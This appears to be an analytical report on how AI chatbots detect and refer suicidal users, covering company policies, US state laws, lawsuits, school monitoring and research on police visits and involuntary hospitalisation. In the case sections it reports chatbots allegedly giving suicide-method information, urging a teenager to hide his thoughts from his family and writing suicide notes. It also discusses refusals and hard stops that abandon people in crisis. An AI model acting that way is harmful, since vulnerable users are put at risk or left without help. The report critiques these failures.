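ChatGPT has a different system for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent and a teenager can link their accounts, which turns on safety alerts by default. If software detects a serious self-harm concern, trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress. The parent may then get an email, text or push notification with links to support, but can't read the conversation.

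When OpenAI launched the alerts in September 2025, it acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but argued that this was better than staying silent. It has not published the number of alerts or the share that were correct.

The alerts reach only families who have linked accounts, and a teenager can unlink them at any time, though the parent will find out. Each teenager can link with only one parent or guardian, so there is no second person to alert if that adult is asleep or away. The alerts stop when the account holder turns 18, so a student who has just left home would have to set up Trusted Contact for anyone to be alerted.

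### Police and ambulances

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. It said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy". Nothing it has published since suggests that this has changed for adults. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) again limits police reports to danger to others. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources, advice to seek emergency help, parental alerts and the planned Trusted Contact feature.

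OpenAI's position on minors is less clear. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) promised that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. Later that month, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* described the process for reaching emergency services as still in development. The company's mid-2026 help page on parental controls covers alerts to parents but doesn't mention the police. OpenAI may have an unpublished procedure, but families can't tell when it would apply.

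The restraint is probably more a choice than a legal limit, since OpenAI's privacy terms for Trusted Contact allow the company to share related information with authorities when necessary to protect someone's safety.

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected users directly to human support. Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns it learns about in other ways, such as third-party reports. It assesses how specific and imminent the risk is, but its public protocol doesn't explain what it might do next.

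A company that called emergency services would also have to tell them where to go, which is hard even for crisis lines. A chatbot company with only an email address and a rough location might do worse.

### Do referrals reach a human?

None of these companies has published figures on how many people contact a human after a referral, or on completed calls or follow-up. In February 2026, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls. In September, a spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. Anthropic's public pages don't show how many users tap its banner.

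People could drop out at each step between seeing a helpline banner and talking to someone. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis see a banner, one in ten taps it, and half of those call. If the helpline answers 90% of the calls, as 988 did in September 2025, that leads to 45 conversations. The tap and call rates are made up, so the true total could be far higher or lower.

Privacy is part of the reason. Anthropic could count taps and helplines can count answered calls, but nobody can connect the two for any one person, because Anthropic doesn't share its users' activity. Totals would still be informative, and they wouldn't identify anyone. Claude and Pi each have their own version of the ThroughLine directory, so ThroughLine should be able to count visits from each chatbot without knowing what visitors had written.

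Evidence from other services gives only a rough idea of how often people act on a chatbot's referral. Fewer than half of the callers in the US study of crisis-line referrals went on to use mental health care. A banner is less persuasive than a counsellor, but calling a free helpline is also much easier than starting treatment, so the figure for chatbots could be higher or lower. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite a study of a children's clinic in which warm handoffs did better than electronic referrals at getting adolescents into care.

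### What the law requires

In September 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation called the new parental controls "incremental steps", in an article carried by DRG News (2025). He warned that without independent safety benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public was still relying on companies to regulate themselves. Since then, several US states have introduced legal requirements.

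New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal content, publish it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. From July 2027, they must also report their number of referrals each year. A banner would probably satisfy the referral requirement in both states, because neither law requires anyone to check that the user reached a human.

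*Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts nearly a dozen states with laws of this kind. State attorneys general usually enforce them, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue. None of the laws sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation.

Several laws, including California's, require "evidence-based" methods of detection, but lawyers and companies don't agree on what that means. Hanson correctly argues that no scalable, widely validated method exists for predicting who intends to attempt suicide outside clinical settings. But California's law concerns measuring suicidal ideation, which is more achievable. Software can spot explicit suicidal statements quite well, and researchers can measure its errors.

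On a strict reading, then, a company would have to test its detector on realistic conversations and know its sensitivity and specificity, while a loose reading would only require it to consult research and experts. The protocols published so far fit the loose reading. Anthropic calls its approach "evidence-based" and cites in-house expertise, outside partners and established frameworks, but gives no error rates for its classifier. Inflection AI promises to add new evidence-based methods over time but names none.

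The strict reading would be more useful but hard to apply to hints and passive ideation. Hanson describes a test in which a chatbot treated a remark about wondering what death is like as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. A company could meet a standard based on explicit statements and still miss people who make such remarks. Connecticut's SB 5 instead requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding to users, a standard that Hanson thinks may be no clearer.

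The reports that many states require have another weakness, because a count of referrals doesn't show whether they went to the right people. Imagine two services, each with a million users, of whom 1,000 are in crisis:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99% | 98% |
| People in crisis referred | 900 | 500 |
| Other people referred | 9,990 | 19,980 |
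| Total reported | 10,890 | 20,480 |

Service B would report nearly twice as many referrals but miss five times as many people in crisis. Regulators would learn much more from error rates measured on a random sample of conversations and from the number of people who then contacted a helpline.

Collecting that evidence could conflict with privacy law. A flag for suicidal ideation is an inference about someone's health, and Hanson notes that laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences. Oregon's SB 1546 adds to the difficulty by requiring detection of self-harm "intent", which software often has to infer from indirect signs. Vermont's H 814 lets people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data, so the conversations most useful for testing a detector may be missing. Hanson suggests that lawmakers clarify how companies can meet both sets of duties, and consider having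 human reviewers look at cases that software may miss. Human review could catch some of those cases, but more strangers would read what people write in a crisis.

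## What happens when a crisis is missed

A person in crisis counts as missed if the system never flags them, or flags them but does nothing useful. These failures fall into four kinds, and each needs a different fix.

| Failure | What happens | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition | Neither the chatbot nor a classifier picks up the danger | Detection |
| Recognition without action | The software registers the danger but offers no route to human help | The chatbot's instructions, and what the company does with a flag |
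| A helpline alongside harmful help | The chatbot gives crisis resources but also helps with something dangerous | The model's training, especially for long conversations |
| A referral that reaches nobody | The user gets a number but never talks to a human | The handoff |

A better classifier fixes only the failure in the top row. Tests with invented users have already found the failures in the middle two rows. DistressBench replies were missing resource steps, and Transluce found mixed replies. Court filings and news reports show how these failures can build up over months of real conversation, often with several in the same case.

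Three deaths are documented well enough to examine. All three people lived with their parents, who learned about the conversations only afterwards.

### Juliana Peralta and Character.AI

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. She had been talking for almost three months to Hero, a chatbot on the companion app Character.AI. CBS News read more than 300 pages of these chats for *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* and found that she had told Hero 55 times she felt suicidal.

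The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes how the chatbot, Hero, replied to one of the teen's despairing messages. Hero asked her to stop and said they had to work through it together. It also suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and advised her to go to a therapy appointment her mother had made.

Her parents allege in a lawsuit filed in September 2025 that the app never pointed her to crisis resources, warned them of the danger or alerted the authorities. The company has confirmed that it first added a pop-up with a helpline number around October 2024, about eleven months after she died. The app therefore had no automatic helpline message while she was using it, but the claim that Hero never named a crisis line in its replies is still an allegation.

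By the parents' account, the chatbot recognized the crisis but did not act. Mehrotra, a doctor and public health professor at Brown University, told Fortune (2025) that he has a responsibility to intervene when he thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide, and that chatbots have no such responsibility.

Before Peralta's parents sued, Character.AI declined to comment on the case but said it took users' safety very seriously. Google, which licensed the company's technology and is also a defendant, said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, and Law360's page for the Peralta case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, lists the agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that they disclosed no terms and admitted no liability, so a court will probably never decide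 what happened. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company filed that October and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

The pop-up referred users to help, but they could easily dismiss it without contacting anyone. When CBS reporters tested the adult version of the app in December 2025 and wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared. They could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked, while still expressing distress.

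### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to help write a suicide note.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family alleges that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent messages to a human reviewer, but chose not to do either for suicide and self-harm.

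If that is right, detection was not the main problem. Even a company that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to ask a person to look.

The scores are harder to interpret because the lawyers don't explain how they obtained them. If they ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool after his death, the results would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation that gives the tool an accuracy of up to 99.8% for self-harm content. This is less damning than it sounds, because so few ChatGPT messages concern suicide that a tool that flagged nothing would be even more accurate.

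The family alleges that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Flags grew by a roughly similar factor, so the share of his messages that were flagged may have hardly changed. A system that tracked this share might have missed the steep rise in weekly flags. A rule that sent accounts to a reviewer after ten flags in a week would have sent his before the April peak. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts the same rule would have sent.

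The system may also have failed to recognize the risk in this case. The family says that it scored the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, at 0% for self-harm risk, although it had correctly identified injuries in earlier photographs. A tool that scores each upload separately can't account for months of earlier messages.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the teen's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later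 chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. If ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times, it must have recognised distress repeatedly. The dispute is then about what else it told Adam, and whether the company should have done more than repeat a referral. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also told the court Adam had described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted. Chatbots often recommend this, but they cannot check whether the other person understood the danger.

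Adam's parents blame some of the failure on a change in ChatGPT's instructions. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed it to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI then instructed it to provide "a space for users to feel heard and understood" when they discussed suicide, without encouraging self-harm. The family sees the old refusals as a safeguard that OpenAI gave up to keep people chatting. But clinicians generally count a refusal to talk to a suicidal person as a failure, so restoring the old rule would replace one kind of failure with another. The family's argument about testing is stronger. Its lawyers cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-message tests and 73.5% of the time in longer conversations.

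In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered this case coordinated with 12 other lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. New cases were still being added in October, and public reports up to then mention no ruling on liability.

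### Sophie Rottenberg and a referral without a handoff

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had set up to act as a therapist called Harry. Her family gave the log to reporters for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

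When one user disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT called her brave and gave her a six-step plan. It recommended a therapist, a safety plan and 988. That reply would score well on a checklist for showing compassion and naming a crisis line. But nobody knows whether she contacted 988. Her human therapist did not know she was suicidal, and ChatGPT later wrote the suicide note she left for her parents.

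This case combines the bottom two rows of the table. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who ran the focus groups on trusted contacts, read the log for NPR and said that ChatGPT responded to what Sophie asked for and not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first and explored why she didn't want to share them with anyone. Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points.

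OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. The family decided not to sue, and Reiley now campaigns for regulation. Reporters have read the log, though no court has examined it, so what ChatGPT wrote is better established than the allegations in most of the lawsuits.

Since then, OpenAI has introduced Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has chosen. Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins suicide prevention researcher, calls it a small step in the right direction. She wants AI companies to work with services such as 988 so a trained person could join the conversation.

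### Why counting deaths doesn't measure the harm

These cases show that misses happen and what they look like, but they can't show how many deaths better software would have prevented.

About one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and many would also have used a search engine.

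The known cases are also an unusual sample. Families discover these conversations only if they can get into a phone or laptop and think to look. Juliana Peralta's parents learned what she had told Hero more than a year after her death. Lawyers are more likely to take a case with a long, explicit transcript than one with a few hints, so cases where the AI failed to recognize a crisis are probably underrepresented in court.

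Even a complete count would leave out half of the comparison:

deaths prevented = people missed × (risk of death after a miss − risk of death after a good response)

Deaths among missed users are evidence about only the first risk. Suppose a chatbot misses 10,000 people in crisis and 30 of them die within a year.

| Effect of a good response on the risk | Deaths with a good response | Deaths prevented |
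|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| Lowers it by 10% | 27 | 3 |
| Lowers it by half | 15 | 15 |

The same 30 deaths are compatible with every row, and also with a negative result if people stopped disclosing their thoughts after learning that the system might alert someone. Researchers found fewer suicide attempts in the US veterans' programme but no effect on deaths, which is a reason not to assume the bottom row.

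Courts decide whether a defective product or a broken promise harmed someone. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight US states filed in October 2026, after Florida filed one in June. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products. The states might win on that charge without anyone learning how many deaths better detection would have prevented.

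It is wrong for a chatbot to help someone prepare to die, whether or not researchers can calculate the effect of such replies on the suicide rate.

### People who tell only a chatbot

A count of deaths also leaves out the people chatbots have helped. Many members of Whiteside's peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts, now sometimes turn to chatbots as well as to other people. NPR reports that they know both the benefits and the drawbacks. Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told The Washington Post that the right support at a critical moment can help someone survive, and that a chatbot or a human could provide it.

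Survivors' reports that a chatbot helped them are thin evidence, and they have the opposite bias to the lawsuits, because people who died can't give them. A person can also feel helped without being safer. Adam Raine, who died by suicide, had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", according to his parents' complaint.

The better argument for keeping chatbots open to these conversations is that many suicidal people don't tell a professional. In McHugh and colleagues' review, most people who later died by suicide had not voiced suicidal thoughts when clinicians assessed them. Some may not have had these thoughts yet, but others probably hid them. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that a free, nonjudgmental chatbot that is always available obviously appeals to people who are afraid of burdening others.

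Reiley believes that if her daughter hadn't had ChatGPT, she would have shown more of her distress in conversations with her parents, her best friend or her therapist. For someone like that, a chatbot takes away chances for a human to notice, but it may create the only chance for someone who would never have told anybody. Nobody can tell from a chat log which kind of person wrote it, or knows how common each kind is. In both cases, the chatbot has received information that no human has, which makes a failed handoff especially serious.

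### What comparison would settle it

To measure the harm of misses, researchers would need to compare similar people who got different responses. A company could randomly assign flagged users to one of two responses that clinicians consider reasonable, such as a helpline banner or an immediate offer to bring a counsellor into the chat, so nobody would have to go without help. If random assignment were unacceptable, researchers could compare users who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, or introduce a feature in different regions at different times.

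A trial would have to be very large to detect a fall in suicide deaths. McHugh and colleagues' figure for people outside psychiatric care implies roughly three suicides a year for every 10,000 people who had voiced suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a trial would need about 1.3 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall over a year. Suicide attempts are much more common. If 1% of users attempted suicide within a year, about 40,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall of the same size.

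Few health services could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT probably has enough users in crisis. Finding out what happened to them would be harder. Researchers would have to ask users to agree to follow-up, or match their accounts to hospital and death records, and the people most afraid of being identified would be the least likely to take part.

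## Harms of false alarms and unwanted intervention

A detection system can also hurt people by acting when it shouldn't. Sometimes the person was never in danger, for example when software flags a homework essay. Other times the person did have suicidal thoughts, but the response was too forceful for the level of danger. An unneeded helpline banner wastes a few seconds, but sending police unnecessarily can lead to a stay in a psychiatric ward or, rarely, a death.

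### Banners and abandoned conversations

Most false alarms are trivial. With ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, even the highly accurate hypothetical detector described earlier would show an unnecessary banner to about nine million people a week. Most would ignore it. The main worry is that people who keep seeing irrelevant banners will also ignore one they need.

Ending the conversation does more harm, especially to people the system flagged correctly. A suicidal person may lose the only listener they had, while a novelist flagged by mistake loses an afternoon's work. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot effectively abandons a user in crisis if it could have helped but cuts them off, and that this may itself be a harm. They also quote McBain and colleagues, who call such "hard stops" a possible missed opportunity, even though the accompanying referral may help.

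### Alerts at school

Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. The software looks for signs of self-harm, violence and bullying, and alerts school staff and sometimes the police.

The companies don't publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from reporters. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) draws on a public records request and recordings of school board meetings. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation carried by Value the Markets, covers Vancouver, Washington.

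| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | About 2,200 students, or 10% of enrolment | At one arts school, about 1 in 4 students |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

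Alert rates differ widely between the districts. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so its total comes to roughly one alert a year for every 800 students, compared with one student in ten in Vancouver. Polk's figure counts only the alerts that reached the district's school safety programme. These may have been the more serious ones, which would help explain why about one in seven led to a hospitalisation.

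In Lawrence, officials considered a little over a third of the alerts worth attention. The alerts also covered violence and nudity, so this share doesn't measure precision for suicide detection. Officials say the software has found dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means between 24 and 99, and all of them fell within those ten months, then 2% to 8% of the alerts concerned an emergency. That would be a respectable rate for something so rare, but the count comes from a district that was defending its purchase of the software.

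The other alerts had consequences for students. One Lawrence student said that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The principal's office called in students from a photography class over suspected nudity, and backup copies of the pictures showed that the software was wrong. In Vancouver, staff called in a student who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene.

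Some staff see a benefit even in false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said that an alert lets her meet a student she may not have met before and start building a relationship. A false alarm that leads to a friendly chat with a counsellor may do some good, especially for a student who was struggling but not suicidal.

Responses to the same kind of flag can vary widely, and the maker of a detector has little control over them. In a 2023 case in Tennessee that concerned violence rather than suicide, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke about killing Mexicans. According to Lurye, police arrested her that morning, and her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable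 moment". OpenAI also has little control over how people respond to Trusted Contact alerts.

### Lost privacy and outing

Monitoring software such as Gaggle collects sensitive writing whether or not its flags are right, so a security failure can expose students it correctly identified as suicidal as well as those whose essays it misread. When the Associated Press and The Seattle Times requested records for their investigation, they accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Newsday reports that these had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them.

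LGBTQ+ students also risk being outed, because writing about distress often includes the reasons for it. OECD's *US School AI Surveillance Sparks Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the outing of LGBTQ+ students among the harms the investigation documented. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, also describes school monitoring that disclosed private details of students' sexuality. Neither source reports how often this happens. For a teenager whose parents would react badly, an alert meant to prevent a suicide could make home unsafe. OpenAI reduces this risk by not sending parents the conversation, but a worried parent will probably ask what it was about.

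*Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, alleging that its monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. Administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists, whose files may identify confidential sources, but the students say the district never honoured the exemption. The district has since quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

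Gaggle's evidence that it helps students is weak. According to EFF, a US digital rights group, the company tells school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, a figure based on a measure it designed itself. Most students who write about suicide will survive without an alert, so counting serious alerts as lives saved greatly overstates the number of deaths prevented.

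### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, the British helpline, launched a free app called Samaritans Radar. When a Twitter user signed up, the app scanned the public posts of everyone that user followed, without telling those people. If it found phrases that suggested distress, it emailed the user and suggested ways to offer support.

Samaritans reasoned that the tweets its app scanned were already public and that friends often miss them. Critics replied that people who post publicly have not agreed to let software assess their mental health, and that a stalker or abusive former partner could sign up and learn when their target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the following year.

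Better accuracy would not have resolved that objection, because a correct alert, unlike an email about a joke, could be dangerous if it reached a stalker. Trusted Contact is a large improvement because it lets the person at risk choose who hears about them, whereas Radar let the recipient choose whom to watch. However, it helps only people who have someone they trust.

### Police visits

Facebook was the first big technology company to send police to users' homes after software flagged their posts or live videos. In November 2017 it announced that pattern-recognition software was scanning this material for signs of suicidal thoughts. Staff reviewed what the software found and, in urgent cases, contacted local emergency services. The company said this had led to more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook had helped first responders reach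 about 3,500 people worldwide, or roughly ten a day.

Facebook's programme, the best known of its kind, led to thousands of interventions, but the company did not publish how many of the people visited were in danger, how many wanted the visit or what happened to them afterwards. Facebook left the European Union out of the launch because of privacy law there.

Its parent company, Meta, still sends such alerts. Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Meta flagged an Instagram video by a 25-year-old man and alerted the state police, who used his phone number and location to reach his home within eight minutes. They found him in critical condition after a suicide attempt and took him to hospital, where he improved. A visit like this is hard to object to, and a helpline banner would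 probably not have helped him.

The state's police say that these alerts helped save 3,011 lives between January 2023 and May 2026, or about 73 a month. They seem to have counted everyone they helped as someone who would otherwise have died, which is surely true of some of them. They don't report how many alerts they received or how many visits were to people in no danger, so readers can't calculate how many unneeded visits there were for each useful one.

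AI companies have mostly avoided contacting the police, but a message to a chatbot can still reach them through other monitoring software. In Florida in 2025, the school monitoring software Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old boy's question to ChatGPT about killing a friend. Police arrested him, although he said he had been joking.

Altman has promised that OpenAI will contact the authorities when it can't reach a suicidal teenager's parents, so the first direct reports about suicidal users may concern teenagers. At ChatGPT's scale, the hypothetical detector would produce about ten million flags a week, including both correct and false ones. Even if reviewers passed only one in a thousand of them to the police, officers around the world would make about 10,000 visits a week, nearly three times as many as Facebook reported for a whole year.

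### What happens to people held in hospital

A police visit can lead to involuntary hospitalisation, which means holding someone in a psychiatric ward against their will. By the best estimates, there are 1.2 million involuntary hospitalisations a year in the US. Supporters expect a hold to keep people safe until the crisis passes and to start treatment. Opponents say people can lose their jobs, homes and trust in doctors as a result.

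Comparing people who were held with people who weren't can't show whether being held causes harm, because doctors try to hold those in the most danger. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem in a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. There, a relative or another worried person can call a public hotline and ask for an evaluation. If an official approves the request, police take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to hold them for up to five days. Police officers and doctors can also start the process.

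Chance largely determines which doctor a person sees, because whichever doctor finishes a case takes the most urgent patient on the list, and the law requires an evaluation within two hours of arrival. Doctors vary widely in how often they hold people. One held only 11% of the people they evaluated, while 46 of the 424 doctors held everyone.

Suppose two doctors work the same shifts, and one holds 64% of patients while the other holds 93%. These are realistic figures for a lenient and a strict doctor in the study. Since chance decides who sees whom, their patients should be alike on average. Any difference in what happens to the two groups should then come from the extra 29 in every 100 patients whom the strict doctor holds. The effect of a hold on deaths is

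(death rate with strict doctor − death rate with lenient doctor) ÷ (share held by strict doctor − share held by lenient doctor)

If 1.79% of the strict doctor's patients died and 1.50% of the lenient doctor's did (invented rates), the difference would be 0.29 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.29, the difference in the share of patients the two doctors held, would give one extra death for every 100 people held only because they saw the strict doctor.

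Emanuel and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023. They measured each doctor's strictness from that doctor's other cases and compared patients who came to the same hospital at similar times. For borderline patients, whom some doctors would hold and others would release, they estimated these outcomes:

| Within three months of the evaluation | If released | If held |
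|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or drug overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Holding these people therefore seems to have nearly doubled the harms it was meant to prevent. Lost stability may be part of the reason, since patients' earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the quarter after the evaluation, and more of them used homeless shelters. The released patients usually got a referral to outpatient care, so the comparison is between holding people and offering them voluntary treatment.

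The result covers only borderline cases, which made up about 43% of the sample. Every doctor would hold someone who had just made a serious attempt and still firmly intended to die, so there are no similar patients who went home to compare them with. A hold might save many of these patients, and the study would not detect it. The study also left out children, so it can't show whether the Polk County hospitalisations helped or harmed the students.

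Which patients count as borderline also depends on local practice. Doctors in Allegheny County held 78% of the people they evaluated, possibly in part because of a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. In a county that holds far fewer people, borderline patients would probably be more seriously ill and might benefit more from being held.

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer calls the analysis irresponsible and wants the paper retracted. The method assumes that a doctor affects later deaths and charges only through the decision to hold, which can't be fully tested. If strict doctors also treated the people they released differently, the estimate would be inaccurate. The estimate is more credible because other doctors treat the patients once they reach the ward, and because patients' recorded traits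 didn't predict whether they saw a strict doctor. But the paper is preliminary, covers a single county, and combines suicides with overdoses in its death figure.

Even with those doubts, the study is the best available evidence on what a hold does to borderline patients, and it suggests that hospital is not always the safe choice. A flag based only on what someone typed will often concern a borderline case. But the study's patients were more visibly unwell than most chatbot users would be, since about half of the reports mentioned a suicide attempt.

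Evidence that covers more than borderline cases is less clear. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study of Californians who went to emergency departments after self-harm, which found no clear evidence that hospitalisation lowered their risk of suicide. The study adjusted for recorded differences between patients but did not randomly assign them to hospital care, so unrecorded differences in how sick they were may have made hospital care look less effective than it was.

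Black people made up 28% of those evaluated in Allegheny County but 13.5% of its population, so they were evaluated at about two and a half times the rate of other residents. The study can't show how much of this gap reflects greater need, poorer access to earlier care, or other people's readiness to see Black people as dangerous. A company that sent more people into this system would probably widen the difference in absolute numbers, even if its detector treated every group alike.

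### Injury and death in police encounters

A police visit meant to protect someone can end in their death. In October 2019 a neighbour in Fort Worth, Texas, noticed an open front door late at night and asked the police to check on the house. Nobody had reported a suicidal person. An officer shot and killed Atatiana Jefferson, a 28-year-old Black woman, through a window of her own home. A jury later convicted him of manslaughter.

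Deaths during police welfare checks are rare, but nobody can calculate the risk per visit because the United States keeps no national count of these checks. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings, which began in 2015, recorded about 1,000 deaths a year. Roughly one in five of the people killed showed signs of mental illness, which suggests about 200 a year. Only some of these encounters began with a request to help someone, and the database leaves out people who died in other ways or survived their injuries.

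The same database shows that police killed Black Americans at more than twice the per capita rate of white Americans. People with disabilities can be at particular risk if officers misread them, for instance when a deaf person doesn't respond to a shouted order. The best figures for transgender people are about trust, and come from the 2015 US Transgender Survey, which had nearly 28,000 respondents. In that survey, 57% said they would be uncomfortable asking the police for help. An unexpected police visit may therefore frighten some of the people it is meant to help.

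### People who stop disclosing

Fear of an intervention can do harm even if the intervention never happens. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts to prevent involuntary hospitalisation. Two small studies support this.

Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent cited consequences outside therapy, mainly being hospitalised against their will. Many thought that disclosing even mild suicidal thoughts could get them hospitalised. Nearly half said they would be more honest if the threat of hospitalisation were smaller or they had some control over it.

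*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation at a Health Care Visit* (Richards, Whiteside and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 26 people who had attempted suicide soon after reporting no suicidal thoughts on a clinic questionnaire. Some said they had not had such thoughts at the time. Others had hidden them, for reasons including stigma, fear that clinicians would overreact and fear of losing control over what happened next.

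These studies show that fear keeps some people silent, but not how many. Blanchard and Farber spoke only to people who had already hidden their suicidal thoughts, so their 70% is not the share of all suicidal clients who hide them. Neither study tested whether disclosure falls when a service starts calling the police. A person who has never spoken to a therapist might react differently to a chatbot's policy or not know the policy exists.

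Even a small deterrent effect could matter, because it would affect far more people than the interventions do. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people would confide in a chatbot, and 20 of them are in immediate danger. If a policy of calling the police deters one person in ten, 100 people say nothing, probably including about two of the 20. The police might reach some of the other 18 in time. But the chatbot can't suggest a helpline or a friend to the 100 it never hears from, and the people most afraid of the police would be overrepresented among them.

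### When people are glad of the intervention

Some people who resisted help later think it was right. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010) followed involuntary psychiatric patients in 11 European countries. After three months, between 46% and 86% of those interviewed, depending on the country, felt their admission had been right. In a 2009 English study by the same group, 40% thought so after a year.

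Both studies covered every kind of mental illness, and many of the patients had psychosis, so the figures may not apply to people admitted only because they were suicidal. Patients who were angry about their treatment may also have been less willing to be interviewed. Still, a large minority or even a majority of people held against their will seem to come to agree with the decision, and a policy that never overrode a refusal would fail some of them. But in the English study, 60% did not call their admission justified.

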